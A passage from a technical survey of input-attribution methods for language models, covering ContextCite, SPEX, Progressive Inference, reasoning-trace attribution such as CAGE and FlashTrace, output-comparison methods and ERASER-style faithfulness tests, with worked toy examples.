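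This matters more as inputs grow. An ordinary linear fit has no unique solution with fewer than $n+1$ masks, so a 2,000-token prompt needs at least 2,001 runs. Even if the standard error is as low as 0.1 logits, around three of 2,000 irrelevant tokens will score above 0.3 by chance, and they may be the darkest words in the heatmap. A sensible precaution is to repeat the procedure with new random masks and ignore any highlights that don't reappear on the same tokens.

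The two main ways to reduce the number of model runs are to score sentences or paragraphs instead of tokens, and to assume that only a few parts of the input matter. This assumption lets the regression work with fewer runs than parts.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses both. It explains which sentences in a prompt's context, such as a set of retrieved articles, led a model to generate a given response. It removes each sentence with probability 1/2 and, for each mask, calculates the probability $p$ that the model would give the original response to the shortened prompt. The response stays the same, so the model only has to process it, not generate a new one.

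The target score is the logit of that probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, whereas a linear formula can, so the logit is easier to fit. For a long response, $p$ is normally tiny and the logit is almost the same as the log-probability. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then fit the scores $w$ with LASSO:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} - b - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

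The last term penalises every non-zero weight, so a sentence gets a score only if it improves the fit enough to justify one.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 runs to score them. Ordinary regression couldn't determine 98 scores from 32 results. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. The measured logits formed four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being present or absent, and removing both changed the logit by nearly the sum of their separate effects.

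So few runs can be enough when few sentences matter. Suppose only one does. Each random mask keeps about half of the sentences, and the output shows whether the important one was kept. Across seven masks, a sentence can have 128 patterns of presence and absence, more than the number of sentences. After 32 masks, another sentence is extremely unlikely to have the same pattern as the important one. In general, the required number of runs grows as $k \log n$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter and $n$ is the total number of sentences. Increasing the context from 98 to 980 sentences therefore raises the requirement by only about half, while doubling the number of important sentences doubles it. The rule gives only a growth rate, so it can't show whether 32 runs are enough for a particular prompt.

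KernelSHAP works poorly with so few model runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the sources it ranked highest had less effect on the response than ContextCite's top sources, especially when runs were few. This is probably because KernelSHAP emphasises masks that keep or remove a single source, which provide little information about the other sources.

Their evidence that few sentences matter comes from a leave-one-out test, which may undercount. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two, so if two sentences state the same fact, the test could count neither.

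ContextCite can detect some of this redundancy, but much less as the number of copies grows. If any one of $r$ sentences is enough to support the response, a random mask removes all of them with probability $1/2^r$, and each sentence's expected weight before the LASSO penalty is $1/2^{r-1}$ of the total effect. With two copies, this is 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. With ten, it is 1/512, compared with a Shapley value of 1/10, and the chance that any of 32 masks removes all ten copies is only 3%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recognise that duplicates can break the linear formula and recommend testing it on a few extra masks. This should work for two or three copies. With ten, each extra mask will probably also leave at least one copy in place, so the formula will seem accurate while giving the copies no credit.

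A user can also select one statement in the response and compute its probability given the text before it. The same runs work for every statement, so analyzing more statements takes almost no extra compute. But if the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the method may find no source for the second sentence, because the birth year is already in the first.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* criticises ContextCite for being sensitive to redundancy, needing a lot of computation and working only on sentences. The last criticism is not quite right, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried words as sources. They suspect that the linear formula fits words less well because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

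All of these methods fit a new surrogate model to each input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei et al., 2026) instead trains one for each language model. The surrogate learns to distinguish the language model's actual prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones, and a second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best match a chosen part of the response. After training, the method produces scores without querying the language model again. But because it relies on patterns across many prompts, it can select a sentence that usually matters even if the model ignored it this time. The paper describes the result as observational rather than causal.

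### Scores for combinations of words

An additive surrogate has no term for a pair of words. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods assign positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately, although the praise comes from their combination. Methods that fit interactions add terms for groups of words.

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) uses a Fourier transform for functions of zeros and ones. It writes the output as a sum over all sets $T$ of parts:

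$$f(z) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|T \cap z|}\, F(T)$$

where $|T \cap z|$ is the number of parts in $T$ that the mask keeps, and the coefficient $F(T)$ measures the contribution of that set. The toy functions have these coefficients:

| Set $T$ | $A = \min(1, a+b)$ | $B = a \cdot b$ |
|---|---|---|
| No words | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| $a$ | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| $b$ | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| $a$ and $b$ | −1/4 | 1/4 |

Keeping a word flips the sign of its term, so keeping a word with a coefficient of −1/4 raises the output by 1/2 on average. This equals the word's score in the equally weighted linear fit. A and B have the same single-word coefficients, but their pair coefficients have opposite signs. The pair coefficient therefore shows whether the words are redundant or depend on each other, which Shapley values can't show. C has the same coefficients as B.

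Listing every set is impractical, since 100 words form 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. SPEX avoids this by assuming that only a few coefficients are large. It runs the model on masks chosen so that the coefficients merge into a limited number of sums. If the assumption holds, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the measurements with certain words switched between present and absent. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of reversals across repeats identifies the set. SPEX chooses which words to switch using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over unreliable connections, so it can identify the set even when smaller coefficients disturb the pattern.

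This makes inputs of about 1,000 parts feasible, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, but an input of 100 parts still needs roughly 20,000 model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. It runs the model on random masks and fits gradient boosted trees to the results. These are a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. It then calculates the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the paper's tests.

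ProxySPEX works best when the smaller subsets of a large interaction also have large coefficients. Butler and colleagues took the largest interactions in samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and removed one part at a time. More than 80% of the resulting subsets were also among the largest. The Fourier transform itself may produce part of this pattern. In B, neither word has any effect alone, but each has a single-word coefficient as large as the pair's.

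Both papers measure how well the fitted formula predicts the model's outputs on new random masks, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. ProxySPEX improves on LASSO by about 15% to 25% on average, and its advantage increases with more runs, while LASSO levels off. This is good evidence that interactions matter in these tasks, since a linear formula can't represent interactions however much data it is fitted to.

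Butler and colleagues chose LASSO as the additive comparison because SHAP had an $R^2$ below 0 in the earlier SPEX experiments, but SHAP's scores weren't necessarily wrong. If any one of ten words is enough for an output of 1, random masks almost always leave at least one, so the output is nearly always 1. The exact Shapley values are 1/10 per word, and adding them up for the words left in predicts only about 0.5 on average, which gives an $R^2$ of about −280. Measuring $R^2$ on evenly drawn masks suits methods that fit such masks, whereas Shapley values give more weight to inputs that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words.

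ProxySPEX still needs many runs for long inputs. Butler and colleagues test it with 2 to 8 times $n \log_2 n$ runs, or about 9,000 to 37,000 for a review of 512 words, compared with 32 for ContextCite's example. There is also little independent evidence for SPEX or ProxySPEX. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that SPEX has been tried on only a few datasets. It also questions a comparison with human annotations on HotpotQA, where answers require facts from several documents, because the annotations list relevant text but not how the pieces combine.

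### Progressive Inference

GPT-type models can evaluate some altered inputs with less computation. Their attention is causal, so each position can use only the tokens up to and including its own. A classifier built on such a model normally applies its classification head at the last position. *Progressive Inference* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) applies it at every position. The result at position $i$ is the prediction for the text cut off after token $i$, so one pass over $n$ tokens gives $n$ predictions with almost no additional computation.

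The single-pass version scores each token by the change in the logit $p$ of the class being explained:

$$\phi_i = p_i - p_{i-1}$$

The scores add up to the difference between the final and starting logits, because each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once. They are calculated like Shapley values, but with only one order of insertion, the order of the text. Redundant words therefore get unequal credit. If "dreadful" comes before "unwatchable" in function A, "dreadful" gets 1 and "unwatchable" gets 0. In function B, the second word gets all the credit.

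Adding the words in reading order can make their scores hard to interpret. Suppose the logit for "positive" is 0 after "The film was", −1 after "The film was not" and 2 after "The film was not bad". Then "not" scores −1 and "bad" scores 3, so a heatmap would show "bad" as the strongest evidence of praise. The scores correctly describe how the prediction changed as each word was added, but they are misleading about what each word contributes.

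The intermediate predictions also have to be meaningful. The head was trained to classify complete texts, and its predictions may be erratic on half a sentence. When Kariyappa and colleagues tested whether a document supported an assertion, they put the assertion first so that the model could use it when making predictions partway through the document. If a prompt gives the review first and the instructions last, predictions made during the review might mean very little.

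The multi-pass version masks random words before each pass to get more varied sets. If the mask keeps words 1, 3 and 4 of six, the intermediate predictions cover the sets {1}, {1, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. Keeping words 5 and 6 as well gives two more sets from the same pass, so the method always keeps every word after a certain point. It then runs KernelSHAP's regression on the sets from all the passes. Kariyappa and colleagues draw the masks so that the resulting sets match the distribution that Shapley values require. Because the sets from one pass are nested, they contain less information than the same number of independent samples.

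They tested both versions on fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B classifiers, with 500 texts from each of seven datasets. The test starts with a fully masked text, restores the words or sentences from the highest score to the lowest, and averages the probability of the correct class along the way, so a higher result is better. These are three of the seven datasets:

| Method | Model runs | IMDB reviews, GPT-2 | SST-2 reviews, GPT-2 | AG-News, Llama-2-7B |
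|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 0.855 | 0.756 | 0.763 |
| Last-layer attention | no extra | 0.873 | 0.754 | 0.855 |
| Single-pass | no extra | 0.951 | 0.840 | 0.817 |
| KernelSHAP | $2n$ | 0.959 | 0.899 | 0.778 |
| Multi-pass | $2n$ | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.867 |

Among the methods that needed at most one additional pass, the single-pass version did best on five of the seven datasets, which is impressive given how little computation it adds. The multi-pass version came first on all seven. Its advantage over KernelSHAP probably reflects KernelSHAP's sampling error more than a better definition of importance, since both estimate roughly the same quantity and $2n$ runs are very few for KernelSHAP. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave KernelSHAP $16n$ runs, its scores closely resembled the multi-pass scores on most datasets, but they did not report how KernelSHAP performed in the test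 with that many runs. Adjusting how masks are drawn made little difference, and it gave slightly worse results in this test on two datasets.

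## From one label to a generated text

A generated text has no single output to explain, so users have to choose whether to explain the whole response, a single token or a phrase. They also have to decide what happens to the response when the prompt changes. Most methods keep the original response and measure how probable it is given the changed prompt. Others let the model write a new response and compare the two texts.

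### The log-probability of a response

Keeping the response fixed requires teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the prompt and the response together and reading the probability it gives to each response token. One forward pass yields all of these probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $L$ tokens, the usual target score is

$$F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

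where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, use this sum. MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, can use the same quantity divided by $L$. The division doesn't affect the ranking of the input tokens, but it makes scores for responses of different lengths easier to compare.

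Leave-one-out, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all linear in the target score, so a prompt token's score for the response is the sum of its scores for the individual response tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this to compare their method with PartitionSHAP, which produces separate scores for each output token. They summed those scores, which is equivalent to explaining the summed log-probability.

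Gradient norms don't add up this way. Suppose a prompt token's gradient is $(3, 0)$ for the first response token and $(-3, 0)$ for the second. The two norms add up to 6, but the gradient of the summed log-probability is $(0, 0)$, with a norm of 0. As in contrastive attribution, users have to combine the gradient vectors before taking the norm. Fits with a LASSO penalty, such as ContextCite's, aren't additive either, because the penalty can set a small weight to zero in each separate fit but not in the combined one.

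The sum also weights all tokens equally, including those the user doesn't care about. Suppose removing one sentence from the prompt lowers the log-probability of the token that states the answer by 2. Removing another sentence, which sets the tone, lowers the log-probability of each of 60 other tokens by 0.05, or 3 in total. The second sentence gets the higher score, although the first matters more for the answer.

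### The score matrix

Computing the scores separately for each output token avoids this problem. In a Captum tutorial, a Llama 2 chat model gets the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The response to explain is "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family." Altering the 18 prompt tokens one at a time gives a 15-by-18 matrix of scores, with one row per output token and one column per prompt token. Adding up each column gives that prompt token's score for the whole response.

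A sum can hide opposite effects. When the tutorial explained a different response and compared "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", the original city favoured "playing golf" but counted against "hiking". These invented scores show what can happen when a user combines such rows:

| | "lawyer" | "Palm Coast" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "golf" | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Score for "hiking" | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.3 |
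| Sum of absolute values | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The sum correctly gives the effect on the two words' joint log-probability, and "lawyer" comes first. The absolute values show that the city had much more influence on which hobbies the model favoured. Someone who wants to know why golf appears should look only at the rows for that phrase. Captum can add up any consecutive range of rows.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* defines its target for a longer response as the joint log-probability, but calculates a score for each response token and adds the results. Because HETA's scores are never negative, its total behaves like the last row of the table. If a prompt word raises one token's probability and lowers another's, both effects increase its total.

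### Direct and total influence

Each row of the matrix is computed with the earlier output tokens held fixed, so it measures the prompt's direct influence on a token. Total influence also includes the prompt's indirect effect on the token through those earlier tokens. The difference is largest for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

Suppose someone asks, "Ana lives in Lisbon. Which currency does she use at home?" and the model writes, "Ana lives in Portugal. She uses the euro." Suppose also that the model chooses the currency only from the country in its own first sentence. To score "Lisbon", a user replaces it with "Tokyo". If the only possible countries are Portugal and Japan and the only currencies are the euro and the yen, the results might be:

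| Target | Probability with "Lisbon" | Probability with "Tokyo" | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Portugal" | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| "euro", with the first sentence fixed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| "euro", with a new first sentence | 0.97 | 0.02 | 3.9 |

In the second row, the sentence "Ana lives in Portugal" stays fixed whatever the prompt contains, so "Lisbon" scores zero for the answer. In the third row, the model generates the first sentence itself. After "Tokyo", it nearly always generates "Japan" and then "yen". Both scores are correct, but a user who saw only the zero would probably conclude that the model had ignored where Ana lives.

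One remedy is to explain the reasoning and the answer together. "Lisbon" then scores 4.6, all of it through "Portugal". Liang and colleagues do this in their main tests, with the full reasoning and answer as the target. But the scores then also cover reasoning that the answer didn't depend on. If the model had added a remark about Ana's name, that remark would raise the score for "Ana".

Teacher forcing fixes the tokens but not the vectors that the model computes from them. When the model reads "Portugal" after a prompt about Tokyo, the vector at that position can still carry information about Tokyo, and the model can use it at later positions. The zero in the example depends on the assumption that the answer uses only the written country. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) shows that real models can behave differently. It replaced the first token of a model's reasoning with one that typically starts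 longer reasoning, and kept the other tokens written so far unchanged. The rest of the reasoning still became significantly longer, so the first token must have influenced it other than through the wording in between.

### Tracing influence through the reasoning

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how much written reasoning affects ordinary attribution. They gave Qwen-3 8B a task that requires finding several facts in a long text, and applied AttnLRP to the final answer. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total score, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer.

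The model may well have read the answer from its own reasoning, so this is not necessarily an error. But the ranking of the prompt tokens also got worse. Pan and colleagues measured what share of the tokens known to contain the relevant facts ranked in the top 10% of prompt tokens. The share was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would give about 10%.

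Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It starts with any method that can score all the tokens before a given output token, including earlier output. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, so that the influences on each output token add up to 1. It then multiplies the influences along every path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the paths. If $A$ is the matrix of direct influences, the total influences are

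$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $A^2$ covers paths with one intermediate step, $A^3$ those with two, and so on. The series ends because influence only runs forwards through the text.

In the Lisbon example, suppose the first sentence gets 0.9 of its influence from "Lisbon" and 0.1 from "currency". The answer gets 0.8 from the first sentence, 0.2 from "currency" and nothing directly from "Lisbon". The total influence of "Lisbon" on the answer is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, and that of "currency" is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. "Lisbon" now correctly has the highest score.

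Multiplying influences can also give credit to parts of the prompt that did not affect the answer. If the prompt included "Answer in rhyme", this instruction might strongly affect the wording of the first sentence, while "euro" depended only on the country named in that sentence. CAGE would still give the instruction much of the credit for "euro". Scoring tokens instead of sentences reduces this problem, but Walker and Ewetz score sentences in their experiments to save computation. CAGE also divides each row by its total, so an output token that hardly depended on the prompt passes on as much credit as one that depended on it completely. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation.

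FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, works backwards from the answer in a few passes. The first pass scores the prompt and the reasoning for their contribution to the answer. The second explains the reasoning tokens, weighted by their scores from the first. With one extra pass, the final scores for the prompt tokens are

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}$$

where $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are the prompt tokens' scores from the two passes, and $\rho_0$ is the share of the first pass that went to the reasoning. If $\rho_0$ is 0.8 and half of the second pass goes to the reasoning again, 0.4 of the total never reaches the prompt. Pan and colleagues stopped after one extra pass in their main experiments because they found that it was usually enough.

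FlashTrace saves time by explaining many tokens at once. In an attention layer, a source token sends the same value vector to every later position, scaled by a different attention weight. The method therefore adds up the weights over the whole target span and multiplies the vector by the total once. It then measures how much the size of the span's combined vector $Y$ would shrink without the source's contribution $Z$:

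$$\max\big(0,\ \|Y\|_1 - \|Y - Z\|_1\big)$$

For example, if $Y = (4, 2)$ and $Z = (3, -1)$, the size falls from 6 to 4 and the score is 2. Pan and colleagues say that the score measures how much of a token's information reaches the target, not the token's causal effect. The score can't be negative, so FlashTrace doesn't identify words that counted against the answer.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, argue that a few passes miss evidence that travels along many weak paths. They work with models that read images as well as text. In one example, an officer's cap supported the answer, but its part of the image ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd. Yuan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such evidence is missed.

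VTRACE adds up paths with nearly the same formula as CAGE, but multiplies the influence by a factor $\gamma$ at every step. The factor matters because the rows don't have to add up to 1. Ten tokens between a source and a target create 1,024 possible paths, so if most links were strong and $\gamma$ were close to 1, a token could get a high score just because a lot of text came after it.

FlowTracer, the method in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), uses attention weights to trace paths and keeps only the flow that leads to the answer. It needs a clearly located answer, so it doesn't yet suit open-ended text.

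To attribute a long response, DeltaTrace compares the response's log-probability after the original prompt with its log-probability after a reference prompt, in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the tokens to be scored. It then divides the difference among the replaced tokens. Like DeepLIFT, it replaces slopes in the backward pass with ratios of actual changes, which Liang and colleagues call secant slopes. In attention, the weights and the values change together, so the method multiplies the change in each by the other's average over the two runs. Suppose a weight rises from 0.2 in the reference run to 0.8 in the original, and a value rises from 1 to 3. Their product rises by 2.2, and the method assigns $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ of this to the weight and $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ to the value.

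The scores can be positive or negative and sum to the difference in log-probability, so users can add them over sentences or passages. But DeltaTrace doesn't trace influence that passes through the model's choice of words in its reasoning. For example, if the target were only the answer about the euro, "Lisbon" would still score zero.

### Generating a new response

The most direct way to measure total influence is to change the prompt and have the model write again. The same method works for parts of the reasoning. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses "thought attribution" for scoring parts of the reasoning and "context attribution" for scoring material in the prompt. *Thought Anchors* (2025) counts a reasoning sentence as important if replacing it with one of a different meaning changes the final answers across 100 new continuations. The important sentences were typically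 ones in which the model made a plan or backtracked from an earlier step.

Comparing final answers is easy when they are numbers or options. For a summary or an explanation, the user needs a function that turns a comparison of two texts into a number. In the 2024 preprint on MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues call such functions scalarizers. These are the main ones:

| Scalarizer | What it computes | What it needs from the model |
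|---|---|---|
| Log Prob | The average log-probability of the original response's tokens | Token probabilities |
| Sim | The cosine similarity between embeddings of the two responses | Text |
| BERT | BERTScore, which compares the two responses using vectors from BERT | Text |
| BART | The probability that a separate model, BART, gives to the original response after reading the new one | Text |
| Log NLI | The log-odds that the original response implies the new one, according to a separate model trained to judge implication | Text |

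Log Prob uses teacher forcing, so it doesn't need a new response. The other four functions require one, in which the model can change its reasoning as well as its answer, so they measure total influence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of the text-only functions gave explanations very similar to those from Log Prob. This is encouraging for users who can't see a model's probabilities, but the tests covered only summarisation and question answering with models of up to 20 billion parameters. The two approaches could easily disagree when a model writes long reasoning.

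The text-only functions differ in which changes they score as large. "She uses the euro" and "She uses the yen" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be very similar even though one answer is wrong. Log NLI should detect the contradiction, but it might be less useful for a summary, where a new response can leave out half of the original without contradicting it.

Once it has a number to explain, MExGen can use leave-one-out or one of two cheaper versions of Shapley values and LIME:

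- **L-SHAP** estimates a part's Shapley value from combinations of that part and its close neighbours.
- **C-LIME** fits a linear formula like LIME, but it removes only a few parts at a time and limits the number of model runs to a multiple of the number of parts, for example ten.

The number of model runs for each method grows in proportion to the number of parts. Limiting the runs this way makes some redundant evidence harder to find. L-SHAP can remove two neighbouring sentences that state the same fact and give them credit, but if they are 20 sentences apart, it may never remove them together, and both can score zero. C-LIME has the same problem when there are more copies of the fact than parts it removes at once.

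### Differences that arise by chance

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different responses. If the response differs after a change to the prompt, the change may not be the cause. Always choosing the most probable token removes this randomness, but a tiny change in probability can then switch an early token and make the rest of the response different.

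Averaging over many responses reduces sampling noise only slowly. If a model gives each of two answers half of the time, the difference in an answer's frequency between two sets of 100 responses has a standard error of about 0.07, so an effect of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Teacher forcing avoids this noise because it uses the model's probabilities directly.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, build the comparison with chance into their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). For each prompt token, it does the following:

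1. Sample several responses to the original prompt.
2. Replace the token with one of its nearest neighbours, which are the tokens with the most similar embeddings, and sample several more responses.
3. Convert all the responses to embeddings and calculate how similar they are, both within each set and between the two sets.
4. Calculate an energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the sets minus the average distance within each set.
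5. Repeat this for other neighbours and average the results.

The energy distance is zero if the two sets have the same distribution. The method also reports a p-value for each token, which indicates how surprising the difference would be if the replacement had no effect. The printed formula has similarities in place of distances, which reverses the sign, so it is worth checking before implementing the method.

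With a p-value threshold of 5%, even a valid test would flag about 10 of 200 irrelevant tokens by chance. DBSA also averages the p-values over several neighbours, and the result can't be interpreted as an ordinary p-value.

A DBSA score measures sensitivity to small changes of wording, so an important word can have a low score. If a user asks for legal advice for a lawyer, the nearest neighbour of "lawyer" might be "attorney", and replacing one with the other should change very little. The score is useful for audits, which is how Rauba and colleagues intend it to be used. One of their examples shows legal advice that depends on a person's name when the name should be irrelevant.

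*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) combines comparisons of outputs with a surrogate model. gSMILE makes many small edits to a prompt and measures how far the output moves with a Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. It then fits the surrogate, a linear formula that predicts this distance from the edits, giving more weight to prompts closer to the original. It measures closeness with the Word Mover's Distance, which applies the same idea to the embeddings of the words in two texts.

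Because gSMILE explains a distance, a high score shows that a word changed the output, but not in which direction. The Word Mover's Distance also ignores word order, so it treats "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as identical.

### Tokens, words, sentences and passages

A model's tokens are often poor units for an explanation. In Captum's example, the tokenizer splits "Palm" into two pieces, neither of which means anything to a reader. Changing only part of "Palm Coast" would probably produce the name of a city that doesn't exist. Captum therefore lets users treat the whole name as one unit. The tutorial also recommends changing related units together, because replacing "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" but leaving "FL" would put Seattle in Florida.

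Scores for small units don't necessarily add up to the score for a larger one, as the leave-one-out scores for toy function B showed. If a method's scores have a fixed total, users can add up the scores of the tokens in a passage, but the sum is the passage's share of that total, not the effect of removing the passage.

Large units require fewer model runs than small ones but give less detail. MExGen gets some of the benefits of both by scoring sentences or paragraphs first and then dividing only the most important ones into phrases or words. For a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word needs 800 altered inputs. Scoring the sentences first needs 40. Dividing the top two into words then leaves 38 sentences and 40 words to score, which needs another 78, for a total of 118. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used this procedure with L-SHAP on three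 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but divided only the top sentence.

The weakness of this procedure is that the second stage can't correct the first. If two sentences state the same fact and both score zero, MExGen won't examine the words in either.

Users can also choose the units themselves. *CafGa* (Boyle et al., 2025) introduces a tool for this. Study participants rated its explanations as more useful than those from PartitionSHAP and MExGen, but such ratings don't show that the scores are faithful.

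### Default settings in Captum and Inseq

Many users rely on their software's defaults for these choices. With inference-based methods, Captum explains the log-probability of the response by default, and users can switch to the probability. If the user doesn't supply a response, Captum generates up to 25 tokens, taking the most probable token at each step. A model that reasons before answering would rarely reach its answer in 25 tokens, so the default scores would usually explain only the start of its reasoning.

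Captum returns both the matrix and the scores for the whole response, but with LIME and KernelSHAP it returns only the scores. When a user defines the units with a template, Captum deletes each unit by default. According to the tutorial, the only gradient-based method that Captum supports for generated text is integrated gradients applied to a chosen layer.

Inseq, another open-source library for generated text, explains one output token at a time, and its default target is the token's probability. Effects on unlikely tokens therefore look much smaller than with Captum's log-probability target.

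## Faithfulness tests for classification decisions

Attribution scores are easiest to test when the output is a single label. Most faithfulness tests for classifiers remove the highly scored words, or keep only those, and measure how the prediction changes. The tests differ mainly in what replaces the removed words, and that choice can affect which attribution method seems best.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

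The standard measures come from a benchmark of seven datasets that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced in *ERASER*. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highly scored words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction weakens without the words. It has low sufficiency, because little is lost when only those words remain.

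Deletion and insertion curves apply the same idea one step at a time. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed them for images in *RISE*. A deletion curve tracks the probability as parts of the input are removed, from most to least important, and an insertion curve tracks it as they are added to an empty input in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

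Suppose a classifier gives the review "Dreadful plot and unwatchable acting" a 0.98 probability of being negative. Method 1 ranks the words "dreadful", "unwatchable", "plot", "acting", "and". Method 2 swaps "unwatchable" and "plot". With invented probabilities, the curves might be:

| Words removed or added | Method 1, deletion | Method 1, insertion | Method 2, deletion | Method 2, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
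| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Area under the curve | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

For the top two words, Method 1 has a comprehensiveness of $0.98 - 0.55 = 0.43$ and a sufficiency of $0.98 - 0.97 = 0.01$. Method 2 scores 0.04 on both. The methods differ clearly under deletion because the prediction holds until both negative words are removed, but they barely differ under insertion because "dreadful" alone is almost enough to produce it.

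Comprehensiveness also depends on how many words are removed. When only the top word is removed, both methods score just 0.03, although "dreadful" by itself raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.93. This is the same redundancy problem that leave-one-out has. DeYoung and colleagues reduce it by averaging scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for images, because deletion starts from the real input and stays fairly close to it, while insertion starts from an arbitrary blank image. It also notes that insertion favours heatmaps that spread the scores widely. The preference is reasonable, but the paper's own attribution method does best on deletion, while RISE does best on insertion.

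DeYoung and colleagues used their measures to compare three methods on classifiers built on BERT. These are the results for film reviews, for FEVER (does the evidence support or refute a claim?) and for e-SNLI (does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither?):

| Scores | Film reviews, comp. / suff. | FEVER, comp. / suff. | e-SNLI, comp. / suff. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |
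| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |

LIME generally does best in the table, with the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. It has a built-in advantage because it fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with missing words, and both measures also use such outputs. A gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes around the full text. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether one accepts that a word's importance is the effect of removing it.

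### The out-of-distribution problem

Deleting words from a review can leave a fragment such as "plot and acting". A classifier's prediction may change because this fragment is unlike its training data (out of distribution), rather than because important words are missing.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this effect in images. A network that classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant colour. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so the drop came largely from the unfamiliar input.

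Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument needs strengthening. They point out that when replacing words lowers a particular trained model's confidence, the cause is clear, but the size of the change may reflect something other than what the model learned.

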